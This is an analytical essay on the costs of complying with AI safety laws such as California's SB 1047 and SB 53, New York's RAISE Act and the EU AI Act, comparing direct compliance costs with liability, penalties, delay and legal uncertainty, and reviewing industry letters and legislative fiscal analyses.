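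Rinehart called his estimates "heroic" and described them as a gut check. By June he also summed up the earlier results more cautiously, writing that the models' estimates had often come close to the official baseline but were higher for later years. He then argued that the wide range of estimates for the RAISE Act showed how unpredictable the law could be in practice. But the estimates might vary just as much for a rule whose costs are known. To rule that out, someone would have to run the same prompts on an old rule for which companies have recorded the hours they spent complying. If the estimates matched those records, the ones for new rules would deserve some weight.

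Rinehart also asked only for the direct cost. The incremental cost would be lower, by an amount the models had no way of knowing.

### What the high estimates amount to

Even if the critics are right and the highest estimates are correct, compliance would take each company fewer than two full-time employees. A person working 40 hours a week works 2,080 hours a year, and Claude's estimate of 1,140 hours for the Commerce rule is a little over half of that. The RAISE estimates range from half a full-time employee to about one and a third, and Rinehart himself described them as "effectively requiring a full-time employee". Even if the Commerce Department's figure was ten times too low, each company would have needed 3,330 hours, or between one and two full-time employees.

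The dollar cost depends on who does the work. At the lawyers' wage, the RAISE Act costs between $108,000 and $283,000 in the first year and between $28,000 and $161,000 in each later year. The same California assessment gives a lower wage for compliance officers. Rinehart suggests also looking at market rates for outside contractors, because not every company can do the work itself. He found rates of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants and $395 an hour for front-end engineers.

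| Who does the work | Hourly rate | 1,070 hours | 2,810 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance officers | $42.67 | $46,000 | $120,000 |
| Lawyers | $100.61 | $108,000 | $283,000 |
| Cybersecurity consultants | $148 | $158,000 | $416,000 |
| Contract engineers | $395 | $423,000 | $1.11 million |

The bottom row is probably the most realistic for a frontier laboratory, because the people who can answer technical questions about a model are among the best paid in the industry. Its figure is about ten times the top row's, so the assumed wage affects the estimate more than the choice of chatbot does.

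Rinehart's highest estimate is also lower than that of The Future Society, which called compliance negligible in its memo. The Future Society assumed that a model of 10^26 operations would need five evaluators, who would work about 4,600 hours in total. That is 1.6 times the top of the RAISE range, before counting the staff who help the outside evaluators. The two estimates cover different laws, and the memo's is for one model while Rinehart's is for a company's first year. Still, an organisation that wanted stricter rules allowed for more staff time than the chatbots that a critic used. The two sides largely agree on how much work compliance takes but disagree about whether that is a lot.

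Rinehart arrived at costs in the billions by multiplying the cost per company by the number of companies. California's risk assessment costs $6,768 per company at the official hours and wage, which comes to $354 million in the first year for the 52,326 businesses the privacy law covers. Over ten years, with the yearly updates, the total reaches billions. Even if all 15 companies under the Commerce rule needed Claude's 1,140 hours at the lawyers' wage, the whole industry would pay only about $1.7 million a year.

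Critics who argue that the direct cost is much higher have to point to expenses other than staff time, namely audit fees, security, and computing for evaluations. The Commerce rule did not require any of these, and Rinehart's method leaves them out.

### The 17% and the €400,000

In Europe, critics often quote two much larger figures, that the AI Act adds 17% to the cost of AI and that compliance costs a company €400,000. Both go back to the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the European Commission paid for and published. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, wrote it with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone.

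An American critic of the Act, the Center for Data Innovation, made the figures famous. Its July 2021 report, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, combined the study's numbers with the Center's own analysis. Benjamin Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also put the cost at up to €400,000 for a typical small or mid-sized company that used one high-risk system. "High-risk" is the Act's category for uses such as screening job applicants or grading students. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, call the Center "a high-profile US lobbyist".

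*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), written by the original study's researchers, disputed the Center's €31 billion estimate within two months. It explained that the 17% was an upper bound that applied only to high-risk systems, which the researchers assumed were 10% of all AI systems, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. The Center had apparently multiplied the 17% by all AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025. Correcting only for the 10% would reduce the estimate to about €3.1 billion, and allowing for what companies already did would reduce it further.

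CEPS had not published a figure of €400,000. It had estimated that a new quality management system, which the Act requires of high-risk providers, would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS thought the Center had probably added €330,000 to €71,400, which makes €401,400. That is a reasonable first-year cost for a company that has no such system and pays the highest estimated setup cost. The company can use the same system for its next product, so the sum is not a cost per product.

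Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, later used this figure to calculate that the cost would cut the profits of an average small company by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a margin of 10%. The arithmetic is right for the first year, but on CEPS's numbers the company would lose about 7% of its profits in each later year.

CEPS was defending its own work, and Mueller had already defended his figure a few weeks before the CEPS article. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), he said that it took the cost of a quality management system into account. Commission staff said that their impact assessment left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had such a system and including it would have been "misleading". A European Commission file on the impact assessment puts the one-off cost per application at €6,000 to €7,000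 for meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for verifying compliance, or at most €14,500 in all. The omission matters greatly for a company without a quality management system, because the top price for a new one is 23 times that maximum.

Mueller did find an official figure that was too low for small companies. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, also gave this one a negative opinion, though it was judging the whole document and not only the costs. The 6% to 10% range that also circulates is apparently the sum of the Commission's percentages for complying and for verifying compliance. It too refers to spending on high-risk systems.

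### Why the European figures do not fit frontier models

None of these figures covers general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) pointed out in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that the 2021 proposal did not class such models as high-risk. Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models to the Act later, so the 17% estimate from 2021 could not have included their cost.

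The study's method for calculating its total is another reason not to transfer the percentage. It divides the value of the AI market by the value of one "AI unit" to get the number of units, then multiplies that number by the cost of compliance for one unit, so the total cost rises in proportion to the value of the market. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, explains this method in its summary of *An analysis of the cost of compliance with the AI Act* (2022), in which the consultancy Intellera adapted it for small companies.

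This method may work for a market made up of many small systems, each with its own documents, but it greatly overstates the cost for a single very large one. Suppose an average system is worth €100,000 and costs €17,000 to bring into compliance. The Future Society estimated the investment in GPT-4 at €457 million, so the method would count GPT-4 as 4,570 average systems, each with its own paperwork. The total would be €78 million, about 75 times The Future Society's estimate of GPT-4's compliance cost and enough to pay almost 390 people €200,000 each for a year.

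The €400,000 figure fails for a different reason. It appears to be the price of a quality management system, which providers of general-purpose AI do not have to set up. Even if they did, The Future Society's total already includes €330,000 for such a system, so using the critics' figure would add only €71,400 for yearly maintenance. €400,000 is also less than 0.1% of €457 million, so anyone who quotes it alongside the 17% for a model of that size is giving two estimates that differ by a factor of almost 200.

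Academic papers still repeat these estimates. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) says that bringing "some AI systems and models" into compliance could cost as much as €400,000, or an overhead of up to 17%. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) puts the cost at up to 17% of an AI system's total expense. The words "some" and "up to" make these statements defensible, but neither passage mentions that the estimates are for high-risk systems, and a reader could easily apply them to the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

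A more recent industry estimate is also for providers of high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models. *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB*, a guide on the blog of the software company SoftwareSeni, reports that a joint industry statement on amending the Act put the initial cost at €319,000, including a quality management system, and the cost of each later year at €150,000. The yearly amount is twice CEPS's, which fits the critics' view that official estimates are too optimistic about later years. But the figures come from companies that were asking for lighter rules.

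A frontier developer that sold its own tool for screening job applicants in the EU would still have to pay for a quality management system for that tool, because it would be the provider of a high-risk system as well as of a general-purpose model. A developer that sold only access to its model would not face that cost.

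## The view that liability, delay and uncertainty cost more than compliance

The companies and trade groups that opposed SB 1047 wrote little about the cost of testing, documents and audits, and far more about lawsuits, vague standards, open-source models and developers leaving California. These indirect costs could reasonably lead a company to oppose a law even if the direct cost was only about $1.5 million per model, as The Future Society's memo implies. But the opponents gave almost no figures for indirect costs either, so comparing the two requires estimating the indirect costs from the bill's penalties and a few assumptions.

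### What the companies and trade groups wrote

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener on 21 August, a week before the Assembly passed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are a national security matter and a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation. He did not mention compliance costs or liability, but he warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state, and quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's concern that companies might "simply not release models in California".

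Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, though Kwon did mention the safety protocols and the new state board. Kwon objected to a state overseeing them, not to their cost, so a cheaper bill or lower penalties would not have met his objection.

Meta objected mainly to liability. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, wrote in June 2024 that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they could not prevent, which would discourage them from releasing open-source models, according to the Politico newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that he also complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers"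 and of a duty to meet standards that did not exist yet. Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which work on open-source software and models, supported the bill's goals but asked Wiener to change it so that it would not harm the open-source community.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, came closest to an argument about direct cost. It called the duties to secure models, write protocols, review them and hire auditors "expensive and burdensome", especially for new companies. It wrote that large companies had "armies of lawyers" while startups would need expensive outside counsel, but it did not estimate these costs. It wrote at greater length about penalties, criminal liability for false statements, undefined terms and the duty to be able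 to shut a model down.

The trade groups mentioned compliance cost more often, but only in passing. In April 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) wrote that the bill created "significant regulatory uncertainty and therefore high compliance costs". In September, CalChamber (2024) and 13 other groups listed "high compliance costs" alongside uncertainty and liability when they asked the governor to veto the bill. A separate coalition of eight groups, including NetChoice (2024), warned him of "burdensome compliance costs". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that the bill would duplicate federal work and that developers of open-source AI might find its requirements impossible to meet.

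CalChamber's "therefore" presents compliance cost as a result of uncertainty. A company that does not know what a court will count as reasonable care may hire more lawyers and run more tests than the law requires. That extra work is a direct cost, but an estimate that prices only a fixed list of tasks, like The Future Society's, leaves it out. If uncertainty doubled all of a developer's compliance work, the direct cost would be about $3 million. CalChamber did not estimate how much extra work it expected.

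Anthropic (2024) expected the bill to cover it and leaned in favour. It called the compliance burden "feasible" "in light of the importance of averting catastrophic misuse", so it judged the burden worth bearing without calling it trivial. It was worried about how the state agency would instruct auditors, and about the Attorney General's power to go to court before any harm had occurred. It thought the short deadline for incident reports, the checks on cloud customers and the whistleblower rules would probably be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

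| Letter writer | Remarks on compliance cost | Other costs named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Slower innovation, talent leaving, conflicting state rules |
| Andreessen Horowitz | "Expensive" duties, lawyers, auditors; no figure | Penalties, criminal liability, vague terms, companies leaving |
| CalChamber's coalition | "High compliance costs"; no figure | Liability for misuse by others, uncertainty, lost state revenue |
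| NetChoice's coalition | "Burdensome compliance costs"; no figure | Unclear scope, less investment |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Duties perhaps impossible for open-source AI; no figure | Duplicated rules, harm to startups |
| Anthropic | "Feasible compliance burden"; no figure | Enforcement before harm, ambiguous audit rules |

Opponents of the EU rules made similar complaints. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies such as Renault, Heineken and Airbus, signed an open letter against the Parliament's draft rules for foundation models. They cited compliance costs and liability risks but estimated neither. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years, chiefly because they found the rules unclear and overlapping. Later that month Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs,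 cited legal uncertainty and measures that he said went beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the Act's duties in some other way, so refusing to sign cannot have saved it most of the work.

The lack of figures is some evidence that the direct cost was small. A company that expected to spend $50 million a year on compliance would have had a good reason to tell the governor, whereas one that expected to spend $2 million on a $100 million model would have had a good reason to focus on other objections. But companies dislike publishing details of their spending, and in the summer of 2024 the bill was changing too quickly for a careful estimate.

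### The study that predicted an exodus

*Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (Encina Advisors, 2024), a consultancy's study for CalChamber, made the largest claim about indirect cost, concluding that SB 1047 would cause "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries to close or leave the state. The study is dated 12 August, shortly before the bill's last major amendments.

Most of the study measures how much California could lose. The state had 32 of the 50 private AI companies that Forbes listed as most promising. Startups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised $27.4 billion in 2023, more than half of all AI startup funding worldwide. One research industry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic employed 111,259 people in California at an average wage of $215,968, and Encina estimated that these workers paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax.

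None of these figures shows that anyone would leave. To forecast the loss, Encina would have had to estimate how many companies the bill covered, how much it would cost each of them, how much moving would cost, and how many would move at that price. It estimated none of these, and wrote that the loss was hard to quantify because the industry was so new. The $1.86 billion is therefore the tax paid by the whole industry, not a forecast of lost revenue. It also includes many people who don't work on AI, because the industry code covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology.

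Encina also reported that the state's capital gains tax revenue had risen from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years and called this a 32% increase, when it is a 132% increase. The mistake understates Encina's own point, but it suggests that the study was not checked carefully.

CalChamber's veto letter in September, less than a month after the study, put the potential loss of state revenue from AI companies and other industries that use AI at "tens of millions of dollars". If that means $20 million to $90 million, it would be about 1% to 5% of the income tax that Encina attributed to the research industry alone. That might be a serious loss for the state, but it is too small to be consistent with substantial portions of the industry closing or leaving.

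The direct cost could hardly have caused an exodus. A laboratory with 500 employees on Encina's average wage pays them about $108 million a year, so $1.5 million is less than four working days of pay. Moving to Texas would almost certainly disrupt more than four days of work. Even ten years of saving $1.5 million a year would add up to only about seven weeks of pay.

So the prediction depends on fear of liability, as Encina wrote, and on whether moving would remove that liability. Andreessen Horowitz argued that developers could avoid the bill by moving, because state law generally does not apply outside the state. If that was right, a company could leave and still sell to Californians. If the bill could cover any developer doing business in California, as other state laws often do, a company would also have had to give up its Californian customers, a much greater loss. Encina did not discuss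 which was the case.

### How large the penalties were

SB 1047's main penalties rose with the cost of training. According to the copy of the bill in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, the Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the market price of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for any later violation. A developer that had used $100 million of computing risked at most $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. With $1 billion of computing, the maximums were $100 million and $300 million.

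These penalties could have applied only to violations from January 2026 onwards that caused death or injury, damaged property, led to theft or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A developer that published its protocol late and harmed nobody would not have owed a penalty, though the Attorney General could still have sought a court order and legal costs. Cloud operators that broke the rules on customer checks would have faced much smaller fines, up to $50,000 for a first violation and at most $10 million for a related series of violations.

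Opponents could fairly object that the bill required little harm before a developer could be penalized. The $500 million minimum was part of the definition of a critical harm, but the penalty clause set no minimum for property damage. The clause also covered violations that led to theft. Read literally, it might even have applied to a developer whose poor security had let a thief take its model's weights, though a court would have had to decide.

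To compare a penalty with the direct cost, multiply it by the chance of having to pay it. For a $100 million model,

15% × $10 million = $1.5 million

so a developer that saw a 15% chance of a maximum first penalty over the life of the model would expect to lose as much as it spent on compliance. For a $1 billion model, a 1.5% chance would be enough.

Other laws put very different limits on fines. SB 53, the narrower bill that Wiener introduced after the veto and that Newsom signed in September 2025, caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that OpenAI had taken in about $300 million the previous month, a yearly rate of $3.6 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $350 billion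 for 2024.

| Law and case | Maximum penalty | Chance that makes it worth $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first violation, $100 million model | $10 million | 15% |
| SB 1047, later violation, $100 million model | $30 million | 5% |
| SB 1047, first violation, $1 billion model | $100 million | 1.5% |
| SB 1047, later violation, $1 billion model | $300 million | 0.5% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
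| EU, company with revenue of $3.6 billion | $108 million | 1.4% |
| EU, company with revenue of $350 billion | $10.5 billion | 0.014% |

No opponent estimated the chance of a penalty, which is easy to overstate. For the maximum penalty to apply, the developer would have to break the law, the violation would have to harm someone or nearly do so, and the Attorney General would have to sue, win and get the full amount. Suppose the chance of a violation is 10%, the chance that it then does harm is 10%, and the chance of a successful lawsuit for the full amount is 50%. The overall chance is then 0.5%, and the expected penalty is $50,000 on a $100 million model and $500,000 on a $1 billion model. With these invented numbers, the expected penalty is less than the cost of the paperwork, even for the larger model. If the chance that a violation does harm were 30%, the expected penalty on the $1 billion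 model would equal the cost of the paperwork.

A developer that fully complied with SB 1047 would have owed no penalty. But the bill required "reasonable care", which a court would have judged after something had gone wrong, so a company could have believed it was complying and still lost. The penalty was therefore partly a cost of uncertainty, and developers who trusted California's courts less would have given it more weight.

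The size of the fines does not explain opposition to SB 1047 very well, because the EU's are much larger for the biggest companies. Google would have had to use $105 billion of computing to train a single model before SB 1047's penalty of 10% of that cost matched the EU's fine of 3% of Alphabet's revenue. The EU can also fine a company whose model has caused no harm. SB 1047 did, however, let the Attorney General recover damages on top of the penalty, with no upper limit.

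### Whether the liability was new

Supporters of the bill replied that developers could already lose such lawsuits. In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the civil code, which already makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* makes the same argument and adds that the bill was clearer than existing law. Anthropic agreed that the bill clarified the law and counted this as a benefit.

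Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, arguing that developers usually have a contract with their users and that California courts often reject negligence claims for "pure economic loss" where there is a contract. This is a fair point about a business customer that loses money because a chatbot made a mistake, but it is much weaker for the harms that SB 1047 was about. The victims of a chemical attack have no contract with the company whose model helped the attacker, and injury and death are not pure economic loss.

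Still, the bill would have added to developers' legal exposure. The Attorney General could have sued without waiting for a victim to do so, and could have asked for punitive damages. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability to customers, including clauses in a developer's terms of service, and let courts hold affiliated companies jointly responsible if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

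Only the damages that SB 1047 adds to a developer's existing liability count as a cost of the bill. Suppose a model helps to cause $500 million of damage, and the developer has a 50% chance of losing the case under existing law and a 60% chance under SB 1047. If the disaster happens, the bill adds 10% of $500 million, or $50 million, to the developer's expected damages. The chance of such a disaster would have to be 3% for this to match the $1.5 million of direct cost. If the victims were certain to lose under existing law and certain to win under SB 1047, a 0.3% chance would be enough. Larger disasters would match the direct cost at lower probabilities, though a developer cannot pay out more than it owns.

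For some developers the bill might have reduced legal risk. Courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, how closely it had followed that protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similar models. A developer with a better protocol than its rivals could have cited that in its defence, though the bill did not make such evidence conclusive.

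Open-source developers had the most reason to worry about liability. In its September letter, CalChamber complained that if a stranger trained a released model further on data about chemical and nuclear weapons, the original developer would be "automatically liable" for the result. That was an exaggeration, since the bill required reasonable care and excluded harms that the developer's own work had not caused or materially enabled. But the developer did have to test how others might modify its model, and it could not withdraw the weights once it had published them. Closed developers such as OpenAI can cut off a dangerous user, but Meta could not do so with its Llama models because it had published their weights. The same clause would therefore have exposed Meta to more risk, which fits the emphasis in Sherman's letter.

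### The cost of a late release

SB 1047 would not have made developers wait for permission to release a general-purpose model, and the EU's rules don't either. SB 1047 left the pre-release assessment to developers, so it would have delayed a release only if the required tests took longer than those the developer would have run anyway. None of the opponents' letters estimated a delay in weeks or months.

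Even a short delay could cost more than the compliance work, however. For a company with OpenAI's August 2024 revenue of $300 million a month, a new model that raised revenue by 10% would bring in an extra $30 million a month. If half of that were profit after the cost of running the model, a month's delay would cost $15 million in profit, ten times the direct cost of compliance. If the model raised revenue by only 1%, the lost profit would be $1.5 million, equal to the direct cost.

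The 10% and the 50% are assumptions, and the actual loss could be larger or smaller. Some customers would subscribe a month later and stay just as long, while others would choose a rival's model and not come back. But 1% is a low threshold for a major release from a leading developer, so a month's delay would very probably have cost a company like OpenAI more than complying with the bill. A company with little revenue from its models, such as a startup or a developer that gives its models away, would have lost much less.

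The Future Society's own assumptions also imply that delay would cost more than compliance. It assumes a 90% chance of a second three-month evaluation, which means an average delay of 2.7 months. That delay would cost the company in the example about $40 million in profit, or 27 times The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost. These numbers would apply only if the outside evaluation had to finish before release. SB 1047 did not require that, and neither do the EU's Articles 53 and 55.

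A court order to withdraw a model would have been even more expensive. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for one before any harm had occurred, which Anthropic thought could lead to "overreach". If a model brought in half of the example company's revenue, a month without it would cost $75 million in profit at the same margin. A 2% chance of such an order would have an expected cost of $1.5 million. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that startups using the model in their own products would also lose access to it.

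Companies might also keep a model out of a market. Andreessen Horowitz gave the examples of Apple and Meta, which said in the summer of 2024 that they would hold back some AI products from the EU. The Apple example is weaker, because the article the firm cited for it was about the EU's law on the market power of large technology platforms, not the AI Act.

### Not knowing whether the law applies

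Several opponents argued that companies could not tell whether they were covered. Encina based this part of its study on a question-and-answer page in which Anjney Midha, of Andreessen Horowitz, asked whether the $100 million threshold included the cost of data, researchers, earlier training runs or the people who give feedback on a model's answers. He also asked whether a company that fine-tuned someone else's model had to add the cost of the original.

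The final text settled most of this. It counted only computing power, at average cloud prices, which excluded data and salaries, and it set a separate $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. It left unclear whether earlier runs counted. The *Coalition letter on California Bill SB 1047*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank, made the related complaint that it is not always easy to work out what a training run costs.

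NetChoice and its allies objected to the average price itself. Large customers negotiate discounts with cloud companies, so the average is hard to know. A developer might pay $80 million for a training run that would cost $120 million at list prices, and not know whether it had crossed the threshold. The ambiguity is real, but the developer could simply comply, perhaps spending about $1.5 million unnecessarily. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore cannot cost much more than compliance, except for a company that decided not to train the model.

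R Street's coalition also pointed out that the threshold would treat similar companies differently. A company that trained a model for $110 million would be covered, while a rival that trained the same model six months later, when prices had fallen by 20%, would pay $88 million and not be covered. That is unfair to the first company, though its disadvantage is again roughly the cost of compliance (1.4% of its computing costs) plus its extra liability.

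Andreessen Horowitz claimed more broadly that early-stage startups' training costs "routinely exceed" $100 million. Its evidence was that several startups had raised more than $100 million from investors. A company can spend that money on many training runs and on other things, while the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of computing for a single model. The firm also counted "at least three" existing models above a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. A new model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

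The firm was right that the operations threshold would matter less with time. It cited an estimate that the computing used to train models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the successor to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 within a year. But computing also gets cheaper, and the $100 million threshold rose only with inflation, so better chips alone would not have brought small companies under the bill. Under the final text, startups that only adapted a covered model, using less than $10 million of computing, were not developers and had none of a developer's duties.

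### What the amendments changed

By mid-August the legislature had addressed several of these complaints. It removed the criminal penalty for false statements, the new state division and the wording that would have let a court order a model's deletion. It limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. After Andreessen Horowitz warned that competitors could obtain trade secrets, the legislature let developers redact them and exempted protocols and audit reports sent to the Attorney General from public records requests.

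Anthropic had asked for many of the changes, and Mowshowitz thought they weakened the bill's protections somewhat. The company called the amended bill halfway between its own proposal and the original, and wrote that the state's power to act before any harm was now "substantially narrowed". It had earlier supported the bill only if it was amended, and now believed the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs.

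Most of the direct cost remained because the main duties were still in the bill. So for Anthropic, which expected to be covered, the threat of rigid enforcement seems to have mattered more than the cost of complying. But Anthropic is only one company, and it already had a safety protocol of the kind the bill required. Anthropic also thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had underestimated the damage from "burdensome or illogical rules" until very late.

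Other critics still opposed the bill after the amendments. CalChamber acknowledged that the perjury clause had been removed but thought the amendments made only marginal changes. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Congress acknowledged "additional flexibility and clarity" but still found "substantial problems". If these critics had objected only to high penalties and unclear rules, the amendments should have reduced their opposition more. Some of them, like OpenAI, wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, which California could not achieve by amending its bill.

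SB 53 met far less resistance from the industry in 2025 than SB 1047 had, and Anthropic endorsed it, as TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reported. The California Legislature's summary of the bill described a civil penalty for noncompliance, which the final act limits to $1 million. SB 53 also has no equivalent of SB 1047's damages clause. This fits the view that liability drove the opposition to SB 1047, but Wiener had also dropped the compulsory outside audit, which made SB 53 cheaper to comply with. The comparison therefore can't show whether the industry resisted less because of lower liability or lower compliance costs.

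### The governor's reasons

Newsom's veto message gives little support to the claim that indirect costs decided the outcome. He did not mention compliance costs, lawsuits, penalties, delayed releases or companies moving away. He did favor strong enforcement, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The closest he came to the industry's economic argument was to warn against "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology".

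The governor's main objection, that the bill targeted large models while smaller ones might be as dangerous, was also in CalChamber's September letter. The letter gave it as one of three examples of vague and overbroad drafting, under a heading about uncertainty. So he adopted an argument that the trade groups had made, but it was not about what the bill would cost. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, the same count that Encina had taken from Forbes, but he did not predict that any of them would leave.

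## What the legislative fiscal analyses measured

Companies and campaigners cited hardly any figures when they argued about SB 1047, but California's legislature employs staff to estimate what bills would cost the state. When a bill would cost the state money, an appropriations committee in each chamber considers it before the full chamber votes, and the committee's staff write their estimate in a fiscal analysis. The estimate doesn't include the cost to companies, though it can be mistaken for that cost because it is official and in dollars. For a reporting duty, for example, it includes the salaries of the officials who read the reports but not the pay of the engineers and lawyers who write them.

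### Whose costs count

The difference is clearest in AB 1018, another California bill, which covered AI tools that inform consequential decisions and would have applied to the state itself. According to the news site StateScoop, the appropriations report on the bill estimated that "mandated audits, administrative processes, staff training, and system modifications" would cost the University of California's health system more than $40 million up front and $24 million a year. The State Water Board expected to pay millions of dollars a year, and the State Controller's Office more than $1 million a year for new staff.

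The report counted the university's audit and training costs because the university belongs to the state, though a private hospital group using the same tools might have spent as much. No state body was likely to train a model that cost $100 million, so the staff who analysed SB 1047 did not have the same reason to estimate the cost of a developer's duties.

State costs also affect how a bill moves through the legislature. At a hearing on 12 August 2024, Senator Anna Caballero, chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said that bills costing more than "$100,000 or $150,000 of General Fund dollars" go on the suspense file (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations*, 2024). The committee sets aside these bills, which draw on the state's main pot of tax money, and later decides on all of them together.

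Suspense file hearings happen twice a year. CapRadio's *California's suspense file shapes legislative agenda for final weeks of session* (2024) describes the process as somewhat opaque, because a committee can stop a bill there without much public debate. California had a budget deficit that summer. Caballero said her committee had to look for less expensive bills and cost-cutting amendments, and she called the process "inexact".

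Only state spending counts towards the threshold, so a bill that cost every developer $50 million and the state nothing would stay off the file.

### SB 1047 on the suspense file

The Senate committee placed SB 1047 on the suspense file on 6 May 2024 by seven votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, and passed an amended version ten days later. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense Calendar* (2024) for 7 August also lists the bill, along with at least five others by Wiener, so being on the file did not mean it was unusually expensive. The Assembly committee passed it with amendments on 15 August, by eleven votes to three.

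BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists three appropriations analyses of the bill, dated 3 May, 16 May and 5 August 2024. I could not find the full text of any of them, so this section gives no dollar figure for the bill's cost to the state.

The appropriations analysis of 5 August came before the committee's amendments, which removed the Frontier Model Division and entered the text on 19 August. BillSponsor lists no later appropriations analysis, only analyses for the floor debates. Any appropriations figure for SB 1047 is therefore for a version that still had the division, and it overstates the state's cost under the final text if it includes the division's staff.

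One 2024 version of the bill, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, would have put the division's fees on developers into a Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, which the division could spend only with the legislature's approval. The bill at first placed the division in the Department of Technology. By June the bill placed it in the Government Operations Agency, which manages much of the state's administration, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed putting the division under a new Board of Frontier Models.

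| Item | Earlier versions of SB 1047 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | No division; the Government Operations Agency writes yearly regulations and the Board of Frontier Models approves them |
| Fees on developers | Set by the division, paid into its own fund | None |
| Attorney General | Enforces the bill | Enforces the bill and receives compliance statements and incident reports |
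| CalCompute, a public computing cluster | The Department of Technology hires consultants to create it | A consortium plans it, if the legislature provides the money |
| Prison costs | Possible, because a false statement could be perjury | None from perjury, since the penalty became civil |

Removing the division cut both the state's costs and its expected fee income. If fees would have covered the division's whole budget, all the savings would have gone to developers. General taxes would have paid for the remaining work, such as the yearly regulations and the Attorney General's enforcement.

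Removing the fees cut developers' direct costs before some of the main letters against the bill were sent. OpenAI wrote to Wiener on 21 August, two days after the fees were removed, and CalChamber was still complaining of "high compliance costs" in September. Neither can have been objecting to a fee in the bill as it then stood.

The only account of the Senate analysis comes from a critic of the bill. Hyperdimensional's newsletter post *California Senate Passes SB 1047* reported that the committee named "increased incarceration costs" as one of the bill's leading costs. The author took this as a sign that the committee did not believe Wiener's assurance that prosecutors would use the perjury charge only in extreme cases.

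The line about prison isn't evidence of how many prosecutions there would be, because the newsletter gives no committee estimate of that number. The state pays for its prisons, so an analysis of state costs may mention any new ground for imprisonment, however rarely a court would use it.

Hyperdimensional also expected the division to have dozens of staff and to cover all its costs from fines and fees. It guessed that filing the paperwork for an exemption would cost a developer tens of thousands of dollars, "if not more". These two predictions are hard to reconcile. If the division had 24 staff at $250,000 each, about what the state's Department of Justice later expected to spend per post under SB 53, its budget would be $6 million a year. At $50,000 per filing, it would need 120 filings a year, but the US Commerce Department thought that at most 15 companies in the country exceeded a similar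 computing threshold.

Each of 15 companies would have had to contribute $400,000 to pay for 24 staff. So either the division would have been much smaller than Hyperdimensional expected or the fees much higher.

### The estimates for SB 53

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), dated 20 August, is an example of such an analysis. It covers SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill of 2025, as it stood in mid-July.

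| Who pays | What for | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Reviewing incident reports, investigating, publishing reports, enforcing | About $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year |
| Government Operations Agency | The consortium that plans CalCompute, until January 2027 | $2.5 million in total |
| Government Operations Agency | Expenses of the consortium's members | Thousands to low tens of thousands of dollars |
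| University of California | Running CalCompute, if the university hosts it | Unknown, possibly significant |
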